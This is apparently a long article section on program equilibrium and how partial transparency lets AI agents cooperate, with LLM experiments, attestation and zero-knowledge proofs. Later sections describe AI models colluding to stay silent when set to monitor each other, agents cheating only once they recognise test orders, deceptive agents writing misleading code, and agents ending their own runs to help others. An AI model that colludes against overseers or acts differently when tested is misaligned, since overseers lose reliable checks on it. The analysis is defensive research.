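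Suppose both players submit this program with e = 0.05. Player A's program will probably simulate player B's, which will probably simulate A's again, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the average length is 1/0.05 = 20 runs, including the original one. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier program copies that move. B's program chooses its move through its own chain, which also averages 20 runs, so both players always cooperate and each get 2.

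If player B switches to a program that always defects, A's program cooperates 5% of the time and otherwise copies the defection. B gets 3 when A cooperates and 0 when both defect, for an average of 3e = 0.15, much less than the 2 B would get from cooperating.

Partial defection doesn't pay either. Suppose B's program cooperates with probability p. A's program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. Since a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself, B's average payoff is

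3[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 3e + (2 − 3e)p

At e = 0.05, this is 0.15 + 1.85p, which is highest when B always cooperates. The same holds for any e below two thirds, so within that range the designer can raise e to shorten the chain or lower it to lose less to defectors.

| e | Average runs in self-play | What a constant defector gets | What the program loses to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
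| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If most rivals are likely to cooperate and each run needs a lot of computation, a fairly large e makes sense. The chain can also be much longer than average. At e = 0.05, about one decision in 170 takes more than 100 runs, which matters if the organiser disqualifies slow programs. Oesterheld suggests that software could recognise the pattern and skip most of the runs, since the chain's result is clear from the code.

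The design works only if each simulated copy draws new random numbers and the rival can't recognise a simulation. If every copy starts from the same seed, they all make the same first draw, and if that draw leads to a simulation, the chain of simulations never ends. A rival that cooperates when simulated and defects in the real game would get 3 almost every time. Programs can sometimes tell the difference by checking which function called them.

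Programs that use different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines such pairings, and Oesterheld explained a simple case to Filan. One player submits the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my rival will cooperate", and the other submits the simulation program. The simulation program either cooperates outright or copies its rival, so it is easy to prove that it will cooperate if its rival does. The proof-based program finds this proof and cooperates, so the simulation program cooperates too.

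Like DupocBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Filan objects that this wastes a chance to exploit the other program, and that most things an agent meets aren't strategic players. Oesterheld replies that whether to exploit such a program depends on who wrote it. A player might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and a second that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. The second program would then defect against any agent that would exploit the first.

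The 2018 design reacts only to a single simulated move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends it and reaches a much wider range of equilibria. The paper also proves that unless the programs share a source of random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's matching programs can. Players who choose simulation because it tolerates differences in code may therefore have to give up some outcomes.

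### Tournaments with visible source code

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and could read each other's source code. Oesterheld recalls that many entries relied on simple checks, such as whether the rival's code contained a particular word. He remembers that the winning program contained the words other programs looked for and defected anyway.

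Checking for a word is too loose a test, because a program can contain the word and still do anything. No rival can exploit CliqueBot, but it is so strict that it rejects programs with harmless differences.

Filan took part in a later tournament connected with the prediction market Manifold. Entrants wrote short JavaScript programs, which were disqualified if they ran for too long. Many entrants looked for a piece of text that would by itself mean "I will cooperate with you". Filan doubts that this fully makes sense, but thinks such checks were better than nothing for people who couldn't fit a deeper analysis within the length and time limits.

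Each person could enter up to three programs and bet on which program would win. Filan realised afterwards that an entrant could have bet on one of their programs and had the other two cooperate with it and defect against everyone else. Reading source code makes this easier because the two helpers can recognise their partner. An organiser who lets programs read each other therefore needs to consider who controls each program as well as how it plays.

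These accounts are participants' recollections and don't measure how much the visible code changed the results, but they suggest that people facing limits on time and length use crude text checks rather than the designs in the theory.

### Language models that judge code

Language models can read a program without requiring an exact match or a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models do this, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the Axelrod library. They asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates, and ran the programs to find the correct answers.

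The researchers used three versions of the code: the original, one without comments or meaningful class names, and one with nearly all names replaced by random text. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 87.6%, 88.0% and 84.2% on the three versions. The small drop on the last version suggests it was mostly following the logic rather than recognising names.

Weaker models did much better when they reasoned before answering. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code was 40.2% when it answered immediately, worse than a coin toss, and 79.7% when it reasoned first. Models were also less accurate on the 85 strategies that use random choices than on the 154 that don't.

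Accuracy in this range could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose two agents each cooperate whenever they judge the other willing to cooperate in return, and these judgements are right 88% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, each agent averages 3 × 0.88 − 0.88 = 1.76. An agent that always defects is misjudged as willing to cooperate 12% of the time and averages 3 × 0.12 = 0.36. Defecting is better only if accuracy falls below 60%.

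That calculation assumes that a defector is no harder to judge than anyone else. The strategies in the test came from a public library, and the people who wrote them weren't trying to mislead a reader. A rival can write its code to look cooperative. The test question was also about play against a very simple opponent, which is easier to predict than how two programs that read each other will interact. Where possible, an agent should run the code as well as read it, since a single run would have answered the test question with certainty for any strategy without random choices.

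### Language models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write the programs. Two agents, both running on Kimi K2, played ten matches in a row. Before each match, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new Python program. During the match, each program could also read the other's current code. The agents played either a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, and the researchers repeated each series ten times.

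Each agent had instructions to pursue one of three goals. Some simply had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible while defending themselves against exploitation. The rest could mislead their opponents when this helped.

All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative ones. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents. GPT-4o classified each program's purpose. By its classification, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely.

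In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next step and choose the best reply. It also planned to include misleading comments and a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, but the finished program had neither. Its functions had bland names, but a careful reader could still find the code that predicts the opponent's move. A newer model might succeed in putting the planned deception into code.

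The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, but increasingly between matches, when they wrote their next programs. GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and relied on the history of moves, much like tit-for-tat, while in the Coin Game they mostly became more complex.

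This makes the experiment weak evidence that reading code causes cooperation, because tit-for-tat can support cooperation in a repeated game without access to the rival's code. A test of the theory would compare one-round games with and without access to the other program's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention a 2020 study by Hutter in which reinforcement-learning agents that were transparent to each other did not settle on cooperation.

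The researchers then used the average scores to calculate which goals would spread if more successful agents became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that only maximised their score took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mixture. Visible code therefore didn't guarantee that cooperative agents would take over.

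In a smaller test, the researchers tried to loosen CliqueBot's rule by telling two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with *similar* programs. The agents wrote their programs separately, so they couldn't agree on a text. Over ten 20-round games, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

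It isn't clear how much of this came from comparing code. The instructions suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a rule such as tit-for-tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did this without comparing code at all would cooperate in nearly every round. Both agents also had the same instructions and ran on the same model, so their programs were probably more alike than programs by unrelated developers would be.

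### Agents that aren't short programs

The theory is easiest to apply when a short program makes the decision. Oesterheld's example is a charity that uses software to decide how much to give to other charities. It could publish the code, and other charities could write software that responds to it. He notes that trading firms have little reason to publish their code, because trading is close to zero-sum and revealing a program mainly helps competitors.

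The theory fits agents built on language models less well. Comparing weights exactly is easy, and many agents run on identical copies of one model. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its context. If the comparison leaves out the context, an operator can tell its copy to defect and the copy will still pass the check. If the comparison includes the context, two agents with different tasks will never match.

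Proofs about large neural networks are much harder than proofs about short programs, and may be impossible in practice. Filan and Oesterheld both see the proof-based results partly as a metaphor for agents that have good reasons, short of proof, for what they believe about each other. Critch and colleagues think the results could extend to other kinds of reasoning, as long as the agents can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about those derivations and how much effort they take. Nobody has shown that current language models reliably meet these conditions when they reason about each other.

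Simulation avoids that difficulty but requires the other agent's weights and context, and enough compute to run a chain of simulations. With e = 0.05, an agent that normally calls its model once would need an average of 20 calls per decision. It also works only if the model can't tell a simulated negotiation from a real one, and models sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

Critch and colleagues defend the strong assumption of full transparency by arguing that ordinary game theory already relies on a good deal of mutual knowledge. For players to reach a Nash equilibrium in a single round, each must somehow know what the other will do. If they can learn that much about each other, they may also be able to reveal a commitment to cooperate when the other does, and so do better than the Nash equilibrium. This argument is stronger for institutions and software that can change their own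 rules and show the result than for agents that can only guess at each other's plans.

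## When agents see only part of each other

CliqueBot and DupocBot need their rival's complete source code, but most agents have much less information about each other. A company may be able to query a rival's model without seeing its weights, and two agents may know only that they run on the same base model. Duclaux and colleagues call this partial transparency and have extended the theory of program equilibrium to cover it.

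### Acting on a belief about the rival

In this model, a program receives a belief about its rival instead of the rival's code. The belief is a list of programs the rival might be running, with a probability for each, and it depends on which program the rival submitted. If the belief always puts 100% on the right program, the agents are fully transparent. If the belief is the same whatever the rival submits, the program learns nothing from it.

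The program works out which candidates on the list it would cooperate with if it knew it was facing them. It adds up their probabilities and cooperates if the total is at least α, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its caution. Suppose a version of DupocBot assigns a 50% chance to its rival being another copy, a 20% chance to the rival always cooperating and a 30% chance to it always defecting. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities total 70%, so it cooperates if α is 0.7 or lower.

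Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can lose to a defector. If the rival in the example is the program that always defects, DupocBot cooperates and gets −1. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about programs that the rival may not be running. They also assume that each candidate program knows exactly which opponent it faces, but the real rival, like DupocBot, has only a belief about its opponent.

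### When a player can switch programs unseen

Suppose a developer has certified two programs, and players can see only whether the other player's program is certified. Partner cooperates with any certified program, and Impostor always defects. If both players submit Partner, the programs cooperate and each player gets 2. But if one player switches to Impostor, which is also certified, the other player's Partner still cooperates and the player who switched gets 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

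Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always change its action by submitting another program that looks the same to the rival. If both players have undetectable deviations, the game between programs has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game, at least among equilibria in which nobody randomises over programs. This is because a rival can reward or punish only what it sees, and each player can change its action without changing what the rival sees.

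In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player who can defect secretly is enough to end cooperation. That player gains by defecting, and the other then does best to defect as well.

An accurate and detailed reading can therefore be useless for cooperation. Adding each program's author, length and programming language to the certificate wouldn't help if Partner and Impostor matched on all three. A crude reading can be enough if it separates the right programs. In the example, the certificate only needs to differ between Partner and Impostor. In *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014), Wärneryd studied players who see only which class their rival's rule belongs to, with fewer classes than rules. He found that any two-player game with finitely many actions has a version with such classes whose equilibria come close to every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what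 it could secure alone.

The theorem also applies to tests that sample an agent's behaviour. Suppose a buyer tests a selling agent on 300 orders before signing a contract. If the agent can't tell test orders from real ones and cheats on a random 1% of all orders, the buyer has a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If the agent can recognise the test orders, perhaps because their delivery dates have passed, it can handle all 300 honestly and cheat on every real one. The buyer then couldn't tell it from an honest agent, even with thousands more tests of the same kind.

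Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them apart from the real situations it will face, and AI models can sometimes tell the difference. The buyer then needs to see something besides the agent's behaviour in tests, such as its code.

### How much transparency cooperation needed

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much agents need to see of each other, using eight programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two always make the same move, and two are DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four simulate their rival playing against simple programs and react to the result. One, for example, plays whatever its rival would play against a program that always cooperates.

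The researchers first studied the game with full transparency and found three kinds of equilibrium, in which both players always cooperate, never cooperate, or cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot at least one ninth of the time. They also simulated 1,000 populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Every population started from a random mixture of programs and ended in full cooperation, with DupocBot surviving.

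They then reduced the transparency, which they measured as the share of a player's uncertainty about its rival's identity that the reading removes. If all eight programs are equally likely, identifying the rival takes three yes-or-no answers. A reading that reveals only which half of the library the rival is in supplies one of the three, so its transparency is one third. In general, transparency is

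t = 1 − H/log₂N

where N is the number of programs and H is the uncertainty left after the reading, measured in yes-or-no answers.

The beliefs are probability distributions over programs that resemble the real rival. A program at distance d from the rival gets a probability proportional to e^(−d/T), so a lower T makes the belief more precise. In one version, d is the number of programs in the library against which the two programs make different moves. In the other, d is the number of edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's.

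For each level of caution in the table, full cooperation appeared at a sharp threshold.

| Caution (α) | Transparency needed, beliefs based on behaviour | Transparency needed, beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When caution is 0.8 and beliefs are based on behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation is an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled without settling and both players cooperated in about 20% of encounters.

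The change is sharp partly because the model has each program switch from defection to cooperation all at once when its total reaches α, and gives all the programs in a run the same caution. A group of agents with different levels of caution would probably change more gradually.

The exact thresholds also depend on which programs are in the library. Even at full transparency, adding one program that defects only against DupocBot and another that defects only against CupodBot lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation from 100% to 97.5%. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. The experiment covers only one game.

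The results above assume one answer to the open question about proof length mentioned earlier, on which DupocBot's matches with two of the other programs depend. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperation also becomes possible in some ranges of low transparency, with ranges in between where full cooperation is impossible. A designer who wants to prevent cooperation therefore can't assume that every reduction in transparency helps.

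### Commitments seen through noise

Economists had already asked what happens when one player sees another's choice imperfectly. In the game of Chicken, a driver gains by committing to dare if the rival is sure to see it. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that this kind of advantage disappears if there is even a slight chance that the rival sees the wrong choice. Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. A leader moves first and a follower second. The leader's payoff is listed first.

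| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's move, the leader plays C, because C gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower then plays C too, and both get 4. If the follower sees the move perfectly, the leader can play S. The follower's best response is S, and the leader gets 5.

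Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it will dismiss any C it sees as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader can switch to C and get 6. The leader therefore can't play S with certainty in equilibrium, and in the only equilibrium without random choices, both play C.

In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out random choices. In the example, there is another equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. When the follower sees C, the sighting is then equally likely to be real or an error, so the follower takes it seriously and responds with C about half the time. This is just enough to stop the leader from preferring C. The leader averages about 4.99, almost as much as with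 perfect observation. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the follower sees the right move at least 75% of the time. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found a similar result for games with more players. Except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise has a close counterpart when the noise is small.

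Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions with economics students playing a similar game for money. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In an extra ten-round session with 10% noise, it rose from 3 to 9 of 11 leaders. Followers mostly trusted what they saw, and the leaders learned to rely on this. The experiment is good evidence that leaders keep their advantage in practice, but too few followers saw C to test the details of the other equilibrium.

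Even a small cost of looking can remove the leader's advantage from committing first, as noise can, according to *The Fragility of Commitment*. Like the investor in the trust game, a follower who is sure of the leader's move won't pay to check it, so the leader can change it unnoticed. In many standard games, equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the follower couldn't look at all. The advantage returns in models where players are not perfectly rational.

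The follower in Bagwell's model decides what to do after observing the leader's move, so it can dismiss a bad observation as an error. A program can commit in advance to defect after a bad reading, even if the reading is probably an error. This makes cooperation between programs less fragile than Bagwell's result might suggest, although the programs may sometimes punish each other by mistake.

### Cooperation from a similarity score

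Programs can cooperate even if each receives only a single number indicating how different they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied players who submit policies whose only input is a noisy measure of this difference. In their main example, each player chooses a threshold, and its policy cooperates if the number it receives is no greater than that threshold. That number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

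If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.8 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.2, so this player's policy cooperates 60% of the time and the other's 80%. With the payoffs used earlier, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, the first player averages 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8, less than the 2 it got before. Neither player gains by changing its threshold, so both choosing 1 is an equilibrium.

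How often the policies cooperate depends on the form of the noise. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and cooperating gives the other player 2 instead of 3. The equilibrium thresholds then can't be higher than the peak of the curve, so the policies cooperate at most half the time, even if they are identical.

The paper proves that, with a suitable measure of difference, such policies can reach every outcome possible under full transparency. If the measure gives the same value whatever the players submit, the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game. A similarity score can also help players agree on terms, which full transparency doesn't do. In a class of symmetric games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, and under some conditions on the measure, an equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs if no other equilibrium is better for both.

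Learning to cooperate this way was harder. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. Networks that started from random settings learned to defect in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. After this stage the networks cooperated almost fully, but they quickly cooperated less once they trained against each other. In 26 of these 28 runs, the pair ended up partly cooperating, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

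Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, showed nine language models a similarity score before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a score, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With one, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. The researchers ran only ten trials for each model and score, so the cooperation rates are rough.

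These models had a different reason to cooperate from the players who choose thresholds. A player who lowers its threshold changes the score its rival sees, but a language model that defects after receiving a score changes nothing its rival sees, so by ordinary game theory it should defect. It can still favour cooperation if it treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Suppose a model expects its rival to defect unless the rival reasons as it does, which it thinks has probability b. With the payoffs used earlier, it earns 3b − 1 on average if it cooperates. If it defects, it expects the rival to defect too, which earns it 0. Cooperating is therefore better when b is above one third. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It holds under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, in which only the effects of a choice matter.

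Language models can also trust a meaningless similarity score. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. An agent could exploit a model that trusts such scores by making one up. In another test, the score reflected how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions. The models often disagreed, so they received low scores and gained only about 2% of what full cooperation would have added to their payoffs. When each model instead judged the similarity itself from the other's answers and reasoning, they gained about 62%, although their answers were no more alike.

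### Good for partners, bad for overseers

These results suggest that business partners' agents may be able to cooperate without revealing everything to each other. Each agent needs to reveal enough to show whether it will keep its side of the deal. For example, a seller could keep its minimum price secret if the buyer could still see that the seller's program never goes back on an agreed price.

The same result is a problem for anyone who uses agents to check each other. Suppose an operator has two AI models review each other's code for sabotage and rewards each for reporting the other. Reporting is defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the operator wants both models to defect. If each model can see whether the other is the type that reports, they can both stay silent in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues note that collusion could undermine the use of one model to monitor another, as well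 as debate, a training method in which models argue against each other.

The theorem about undetectable deviations suggests a defence in which each model can report the other without the other foreseeing it, so that mutual silence is no longer an equilibrium. This works in a single encounter between models that respond to their own rewards. If they meet repeatedly, one may learn from the consequences that the other reported it, and may stop reporting to get the other to stop too.

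Hiding the models from each other may also fail if they reason from similarity. A model that expects its copy to make the same choice may stay silent even though it could report without being seen. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, most models cooperated when the scores were high, even though the scores contained no information about the rival's plans. The researchers warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. An operator could use models from different developers, but those may behave alike too. The five models the researchers compared had similarity scores of at least 62% on three of the four question sets.

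Researchers have little direct evidence of how much mutual knowledge contributes to collusion in deployed systems. Duclaux and colleagues cite the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This apparent self-sacrifice may reflect only a shared goal, which can produce such behaviour without any agent reading another's internal state.

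In the experiment with eight programs, cooperation depended on what the programs could see of each other. An overseer can therefore inspect both agents closely without making collusion easier, as long as neither agent learns what the overseer finds.

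## Deciding what to reveal and checking that it is true

Someone has to decide what agents can see of each other's internal state. This might be the operator of a marketplace, or a company deciding what its own agent will show. Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a problem for a designer, who chooses what each program can observe about the others. The designer also needs to check that an agent is showing its real internal state, since its owner could display one program and run another.

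### Five questions in order

The designer should first ask where the agents' interests conflict, preferably for each item of information rather than for the relationship as a whole. A supplier and its customer both gain if the customer knows when the goods will arrive, but only the customer gains if it knows the supplier's lowest price.

The second question is who can read whom. In the trust game, only the investor needs to read the other player, while program equilibrium requires each program to read the other. The designer should answer by listing the access each agent actually has, which may be wider than anyone intended.

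The third question is whether the agents know about the reading. An agent that is known to read its opponent can do worse than one that can't, as in the game of Chicken. But if the aim is cooperation, the agents have to know, because otherwise being read gives them no reason to behave well.

The designer also has to consider who can change the program after it is inspected. If the owner can replace it, the reading is at best a forecast and can't serve as a commitment. If the reader can change it, the reader can alter how the owner behaves, which is more serious than a loss of privacy.

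Letting one agent read another's internal state can harm outsiders, which can be a reason to refuse access even when both agents want it. Two bidders who read each other's bids may both gain at the seller's expense, and AI systems that are supposed to check each other may collude.

### What the protections can and can't do

Isolation puts each agent in its own process, under its own account, with its own files and cache. This stops agents from reading each other's state directly, but some information can still leak. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that an observer who can't open an agent's messages may still see which tool it called, which other agents it contacted and how many rounds a task took. If a negotiating agent always consults its owner when an offer comes close to its limit, the pause reveals the limit. The owner can fix this by having the agent reply after a constant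 delay.

Memory is often the weakest part of the isolation. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, Chris Latimer, chief executive of Vectorize, describes finding access keys and confidential documents in plain text in coding agents' memory. He says most products keep one user's memories out of another user's sessions, but few can give team members different levels of access. A designer who wants a partner's agent to read only some of an agent's notes may therefore have to copy the shareable notes to a separate place.

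Such a copy, made at a stated time, also lets the partner's agent read the notes while only the owner's software can change the original. It wouldn't protect the partner's agent from picking up false or harmful instructions in the notes.

An agent can also withhold its bargaining limit, the worst terms it would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies settings where a counterpart that learned an agent's private information would push the agent to that limit. It finds that in some equilibria, an agent with evidence it could show ends up worse off than if it had none.

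For example, suppose a seller makes one final offer to a buyer whose budget is equally likely to be 60, 80 or 100, and the goods cost the seller nothing. If buyers can't prove their budgets, the seller does best to charge 60, which every buyer accepts. Charging 80 would earn about 53 on average, and charging 100 about 33. At a price of 60, buyers with budgets of 60, 80 and 100 keep 0, 20 and 40 respectively.

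If buyers can prove their budgets, the seller may assume that anyone who offers no proof has 100, and charge that. A buyer with a smaller budget can then buy only by proving it, and the seller charges all of it, so every buyer spends their whole budget. The old outcome, in which nobody offers proof and everyone pays 60, is also an equilibrium, but the buyers can't be sure of getting it. An owner may therefore do better with an agent that can't prove its budget.

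### Publishing a strategy without its random seed

In a zero-sum game, a player can publish an equilibrium strategy without weakening what the strategy guarantees. Let u(x, y) be the player's average payoff when it uses the mixed strategy x and its rival does y. An equilibrium strategy x* is one that makes the player's worst case as good as possible. If v is the payoff in that worst case, then

u(x*, y) ≥ v for every y

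The inequality holds whatever the rival does, including anything it chooses after reading x*. Publishing x* can still help a rival that would otherwise have made a mistake, but it can't reduce the player's expected payoff below v.

Suppose an owner has one guard and two warehouses, with goods worth 3 in the first and 1 in the second. A thief robs one warehouse each night and gets the goods if the guard is at the other. If the guard is at the first warehouse with probability p, robbing it earns the thief 3(1 − p) on average, and robbing the second earns p. The owner does best by making these equal, which gives p = 3/4. The thief then averages 0.75 from either warehouse and gains nothing by knowing p.

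A thief who can read the random seed knows where the guard will be and robs the other warehouse. This earns 1 on three quarters of nights and 3 on the rest, an average of 1.5, which is twice what the thief would earn without the seed. Publishing the strategy is also dangerous if it isn't an equilibrium strategy. If the owner splits the guard's time equally and the thief finds out, robbing the first warehouse every night also earns an average of 1.5.

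The owner can protect the draw by making it after the thief's last chance to read. If the thief copies the generator's state at noon and the owner takes a new seed at dusk from a physical source of noise, the copy is useless. This defence fails if the thief can read the state again after dusk, work out the new seed from the old one, or overwrite the new seed. It also doesn't help an agent that wants others to predict it, such as a partner in a joint task.

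Sometimes two agents need a random result that both can trust, for example to decide who makes the first offer, so neither should choose it alone. Each can pick a secret number, publish a fingerprint that fixes the number without revealing it, and reveal the number after both fingerprints are published. If the sum of the numbers is even, one agent makes the first offer, and if it is odd, the other does. An agent that picks its number at random knows the result is fair whatever the other picked, although the agent that reveals last could still refuse to continue if it dislikes the result.

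### Checking that the program on show is the one running

An owner could let a rival inspect a cooperative program and then run one that defects. A hash, or fingerprint, of the program partly helps with this problem. It is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the number. The rival can use it to check that two files match, but not to find out which file a remote machine is running.

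*AViD Workshop 2026* reports particular interest in proving which version of an AI model is running. Such a proof would let a user check that a model is the one outside evaluators tested. It would also distinguish Partner from Impostor, the certified programs in the earlier example, provided the certificate named only one of them.

Attestation gets this evidence from secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment. It usually works in four steps.

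1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads, and keeps the program's memory encrypted so that the machine's owner can't read or change it.
2. The reader sends the chip a fresh random number, which stops the owner from answering with an old report.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The reader checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected.

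Chips can produce an attestation quickly, so the method suits agents that have to act within seconds. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one maker's version, explains that attestation shows which code the chip loaded, not whether that code is correct. A language-model agent should also report a fingerprint of its context, since agents with identical weights can behave differently in different contexts.

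The reader also has to trust the chip. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 in which someone inserts a device between a computer's memory and its socket. Current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and the attacks use this regularity to extract secrets. A newer attack uses a similar device to feed old encrypted data back to the processor, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

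All three attacks require physical access to the machine, and the AMD primer excludes such attacks from those the hardware is meant to prevent. This is a bigger problem between rival agents than in ordinary cloud computing, because a company that runs its agent on its own server has both the access and a motive to use it. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. Rivals who rely on attestation should therefore run their agents on machines that neither of them controls.

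Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's first chips of this type derive their signing keys. An attacker with that secret could sign false reports, so a reader should reject reports from that generation of chips. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research on a different weakness, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client can verify a genuine machine and still send its data to a compromised one, because the check covers the software but not the server's location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.

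### Zero-knowledge proofs about neural networks

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation is correct without revealing its private data or requiring trust in a chip maker. The owner of a neural network first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the owner to one set of weights. With each output, the owner then supplies a proof that the committed network produced it from a given input.

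*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The owner's software, called the prover, rewrites the network's calculations as equations in whole numbers, usually keeping only remainders after division by a large prime. For functions that are awkward to write this way, it uses tables of valid inputs and outputs. Much of the remaining calculation consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds.

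For example, let f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of f with x and y each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 13.

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, and sends the result, 3 + 7x. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 3 and 10, which add up to 13 as claimed. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 38.
2. The prover sends f(5, y) = 11 + 16y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 11 and 27, which add up to 38. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where the formula gives 75.
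3. The verifier checks that f(5, 4) is 75.

A prover that claimed a total of 14 would have to send a different straight line in the first round. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at an x picked at random from billions of possible values. The prover would then need another false formula in the next round, and the false claim would have almost no chance of passing every check. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

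Checking the proof is easy, but producing it takes far more computation than running the network. The table gives results for three systems, each using a single graphics processor, though not the same kind.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Size of one proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | About 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | About 44 | About 141 MB | No |
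| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 | About 19 MB | Yes |

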